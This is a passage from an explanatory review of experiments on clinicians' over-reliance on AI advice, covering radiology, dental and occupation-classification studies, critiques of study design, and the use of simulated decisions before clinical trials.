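Most experiments on over-reliance use laypeople, which might explain why so many participants follow bad advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested whether doctors do better. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases from an X-ray, a short description of the patient and a piece of advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the doctors believed it came from an AI.

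Radiologists made fewer mistakes overall than the other doctors, but the quality of the advice affected both groups about equally. Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other doctors' accuracy was about 38 points higher. Radiologists also rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but labeling it as AI advice did not significantly change their diagnoses.

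Gaube and colleagues call doctors "susceptible" if they gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong. The table compares their results with what chance would produce if every doctor in a group were equally likely to be misled. The chance figures are calculated from each group's average accuracy on those two cases.

| Diagnoses when the advice was wrong | Radiologists | Expected by chance | Other doctors | Expected by chance |
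|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 28% | 25% | 42% | 39% |
| One right | 44% | 50% | 41% | 47% |
| Both right | 28% | 25% | 17% | 14% |

The results are close to what chance would produce, so they provide little evidence that some doctors are especially gullible. With only two wrong pieces of advice per person, many doctors would have failed both times by chance. A hospital could not use such a test to decide who needs extra training.

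The experiment also cannot show how many mistakes the wrong advice caused, because nobody read the X-rays without advice. The researchers chose some cases with abnormalities in places where doctors often miss them, so some doctors might have made the same mistakes alone. The advice was also on the screen from the start, whereas in practice doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague. Gaube and colleagues suggest that seeing a diagnosis first may have led participants to look for evidence that fitted it.

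The experiment shows that replacing online participants with specialists would not eliminate over-reliance in laboratory studies. It does not show how often radiologists at work would follow bad advice, because the participants were mostly under 35 and knew that no patient depended on their answers.

### AI predictions and patient history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and at other times they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

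Radiologists estimated the probability that each possible abnormality was present. Five chest specialists had already read the same cases, and the researchers used their average opinion as the correct answer (1 if the abnormality was present and 0 if not). The radiologists' estimates were off by 0.22 on average. Seeing the patient's history reduced this error by 4.0%, or a little less than 0.01.

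The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not reduce their average error. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when it gave a middling probability.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two sources of evidence:

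log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives equal weight to her own reading (d = 1) and to what the AI adds to it (b = 1). The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (b was smaller than d). They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray as their own reading.

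For example, suppose a radiologist's own reading gives odds of 2 to 1 that a patient's lung is abnormal, and the AI's output would triple the odds if it were independent evidence. If she treats it as independent, she arrives at 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. But if the AI has mostly detected the same shadow she has, the correct odds might be only 2.5 to 1, or 71%. Even if she gives the AI half the weight (b = 0.5), her odds are about 3.5 to 1, or 78%, which is still too high. In the model, counting the same evidence twice can make the AI harmful, while giving it too little weight never does so on its own.

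Researchers who ran an experiment with radiologists concluded that hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and seldom to a radiologist using the AI. That advice depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes when they use the AI, and training might correct those. It also depends on the AI, which in this experiment was a 2019 model.

The 4% benefit measured for patient history could be too high or too low. The specialists who set the correct answers had read the history too, so participants who read it may have come closer to those answers partly because they were reading the same notes. But none of the patients had earlier X-rays, which are among the things radiologists most want to see, so the benefit of context in ordinary work could be greater than 4%.

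The same experiment tested the effect of stakes by giving a randomly chosen group of the radiologists the chance to win $120 for accurate estimates. This made no significant difference to the results. The participants also did about as well as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the X-rays for patient care. Professionals doing familiar work may make a similar effort whether or not much depends on it, unlike people solving mazes for a cent. But the prize depended partly on a random draw, so the reward for a slightly better answer was small, and losing a chance at $120 is much less serious than missing a patient's cancer.

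### Long series of decisions

Participants in experiments on AI advice often make 20 to 50 decisions in a row, and they may get tired and start to accept whatever the AI suggests. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from a list of five. An AI suggested an answer and was wrong once in every block of five biographies. Some participants read all 50 in one session, and the others read five at a time with at least an hour between sessions. About half of each group also saw which words had influenced the AI.

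In the single long session, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last, while participants spent less and less time on each biography. But short sessions did not clearly help. Among people who saw explanations, those in short sessions accepted wrong answers about 11 points more often than those in the long session. Among people who saw no explanations, the two groups accepted wrong answers about equally often on average.

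These estimates are less certain than they look because the analysis compares block averages as if different people had produced each one. When the researchers compared participants instead, the type of session made no significant difference (p = 0.21). The ten short sessions may also have done little to reduce boredom, since participants complained about having so many. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the long series caused the rise or whether people come to trust an AI more as they use it, which could also happen in a hospital.

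A trial can also go wrong if its design ignores such changes. Wang and Baiocchi show this for trials in which each person decides some cases with the AI and others without it, chosen at random. Suppose people follow an AI more often as they get used to it. In a long trial of this kind, under simple assumptions, the estimated benefit is off by

error = −(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × h

where p is the share of cases with the AI, a is the AI's accuracy on yes/no decisions, and h is how much more often people follow the AI after constant use than on first use. If p is 0.5, a is 0.8 and h is 0.2, the trial understates the benefit of constant use by six percentage points. People who use the AI in every case would gain 12 points of accuracy from their growing habit, but in the trial they use it half the time and gain only six. If people instead grow tired of false alarms and start ignoring the AI, the trial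 overstates the benefit.

The Dane County trial had a similar design, since judges saw the risk score in every other case. Wang and Baiocchi note that the trial's researchers found no effect of one case on the next, but that their test may have been too weak to detect one.

Researchers have proposed a trial in which some people always have the AI, some never do, and others gain or lose it partway through. Comparing people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it would show whether users had become less skilled. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison group. The proposed design needs many participants. In simulations of growing reliance on the AI, it gave better estimates than a simpler design only with at least 175 decision-makers when reliance was strong, and nearly 3,700 when it was weak. The median trial in the researchers' review had 89 decision-makers.

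In that review, 75% of trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases. The median participant made 28 decisions, which a busy radiologist could make in a morning.

### Criticism from clinicians

*Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues, 2025) describes a study whose participants objected to its design. Ten dental specialists diagnosed mouth sores from photographs, with an AI that classified each sore as cancer, an ordinary ulcer or an injury. They used one version of the software that showed everything at once and another that required a diagnosis before it revealed the AI's answer, then gave further information in steps.

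Reliance on the AI rose from 0.10 to 0.14 with the stepwise version, although the researchers had expected it to fall. They measured reliance as how far people moved from their first answer towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With only ten participants, the increase could easily be due to chance, but one participant did say that the stepwise version "seems to have a machine that thinks". Making people answer first is a common remedy for over-reliance, so it would be worth testing whether the pause makes software seem more thoughtful.

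In interviews, the dentists said that they never diagnose from a photograph alone. "We don't actually work this way," said a senior clinician, who would also want to know whether the patient smoked, wore braces or was old. They expected to consult an AI only in difficult cases, not for one patient after another. They also considered their own confidence and the harm a mistake would do, which a simple accuracy score does not measure.

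Some of these problems are easy to fix. Turchi and colleagues suggest showing participants the patient's age, smoking history and medicines, even if the AI cannot use them. The radiology experiment shows that this is feasible and that the information helps. Researchers could also let participants choose when to ask the AI. That would be more realistic but harder to analyse because people would ask mainly about the cases they found difficult.

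The researchers also blame over-reliance on showing cases in rapid series, citing Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found that over-reliance rose during a series, but they did not show that a slower pace would prevent it.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the usual measures in studies of clinical AI, which are trust, reliance, acceptance and performance (TRAP). These measures suit a system that makes the same yes/no decision as the clinician. But clinicians often use AI in other ways, such as following part of a treatment recommendation or using an explanation to justify a decision to a colleague or patient. An experiment that records only whether clinicians agreed with the AI would not capture these uses.

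They also argue that a wrong diagnosis from an AI may not harm a patient, because it might prompt the doctor to order a test or an earlier follow-up that turns out to be useful. An experiment that ends with the diagnosis would count only the error. This is a fair criticism of such experiments, but the extra test could also waste money. In the Nigerian clinics, advice from a language model led health workers to order more tests that doctors considered useless.

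The paper argues a position and does not measure how much of this other value exists. Clinicians' belief that a tool is valuable is not enough to show that it is. In the Stanford colonoscopy study, most doctors wanted to keep software that had not raised their detection rate. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of trust and reliance, but they want researchers to decide what a system is for and then test that as realistically as possible. For example, participants in a radiology study could write a free-text diagnosis, as they would for a patient, instead of clicking to accept the AI's.

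They also warn against combining results from systems with different roles. An AI that sounds a bedside alarm and one that answers a doctor's questions may both be called "decision support", but there is little reason to expect people to rely on them in the same way.

### Simulated decisions as a filter before a trial

Despite these faults, laboratory studies may be the best way to avoid wasting money on a trial. Wyatt (2024), in *Improving the impact of AI in practice*, argues that many developers test an algorithm's accuracy and then assume the only next step is a randomised trial in a hospital. Before such a trial can start, the hospital has to connect the software to patient records, match up the clinical codes and check the software's security. The trial may then fail for a trivial reason, such as badly worded advice.

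Wyatt recommends testing the software on simulated decisions first. Doctors read a written case, answer questions about it, see the AI's advice and answer again. Developers can compare different wordings or layouts and ask the doctors what they think of them. They do not need a working AI, because they can write the advice themselves. He cites a study of prescribing alerts that tested junior doctors this way.

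The case for such a filter requires only that a design that fails in the laboratory usually fails in a clinic too, not that laboratory results match those in practice. That seems plausible when the fault is in the display. Doctors who misunderstand a warning when they have plenty of time and no other tasks are unlikely to understand it when patients are waiting. The old mammography software, for example, would have failed such a test with radiologists.

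A laboratory test can also screen out a useful tool. In Nairobi, AI Consult barely reduced treatment errors in the first month and did better after Penda had coached its staff and made the tool faster. A one-hour test with written cases might have ended the project. Passing such a test proves even less than failing it, because written cases can't show whether the advice will arrive too late or whether the clinic's internet connection will be good enough.

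Wyatt adds that simulated decisions provide the data for working out how many patients a trial needs. This is riskier than using them to choose a wording, because the answer depends heavily on the expected effect. For a yes/no outcome, a common approximation is

patients per group = 16 × r × (1 − r) / e²

where r is the average rate of the outcome and e is the difference the trial should be able to detect. If r is 40% and doctors in the laboratory improve by ten percentage points, the formula gives 384 patients per group. If the true improvement in the clinic is five points, the trial needs 1,536, and one with 384 would probably miss it.

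Some of these problems show up only when clinicians use a system with real patients, which they can do on a small scale before a full trial. The DECIDE-AI guideline (Vasey et al., 2022) is a checklist of what researchers should report about this stage. It does not prescribe how to run the study. The items include who used the system and what training they had, how it fitted into their work, how often they departed from its advice and why, what errors occurred, and whether anyone modified the system during the study. At Penda, early use of this kind led to the switch from a button to automatic checks before the first trial.
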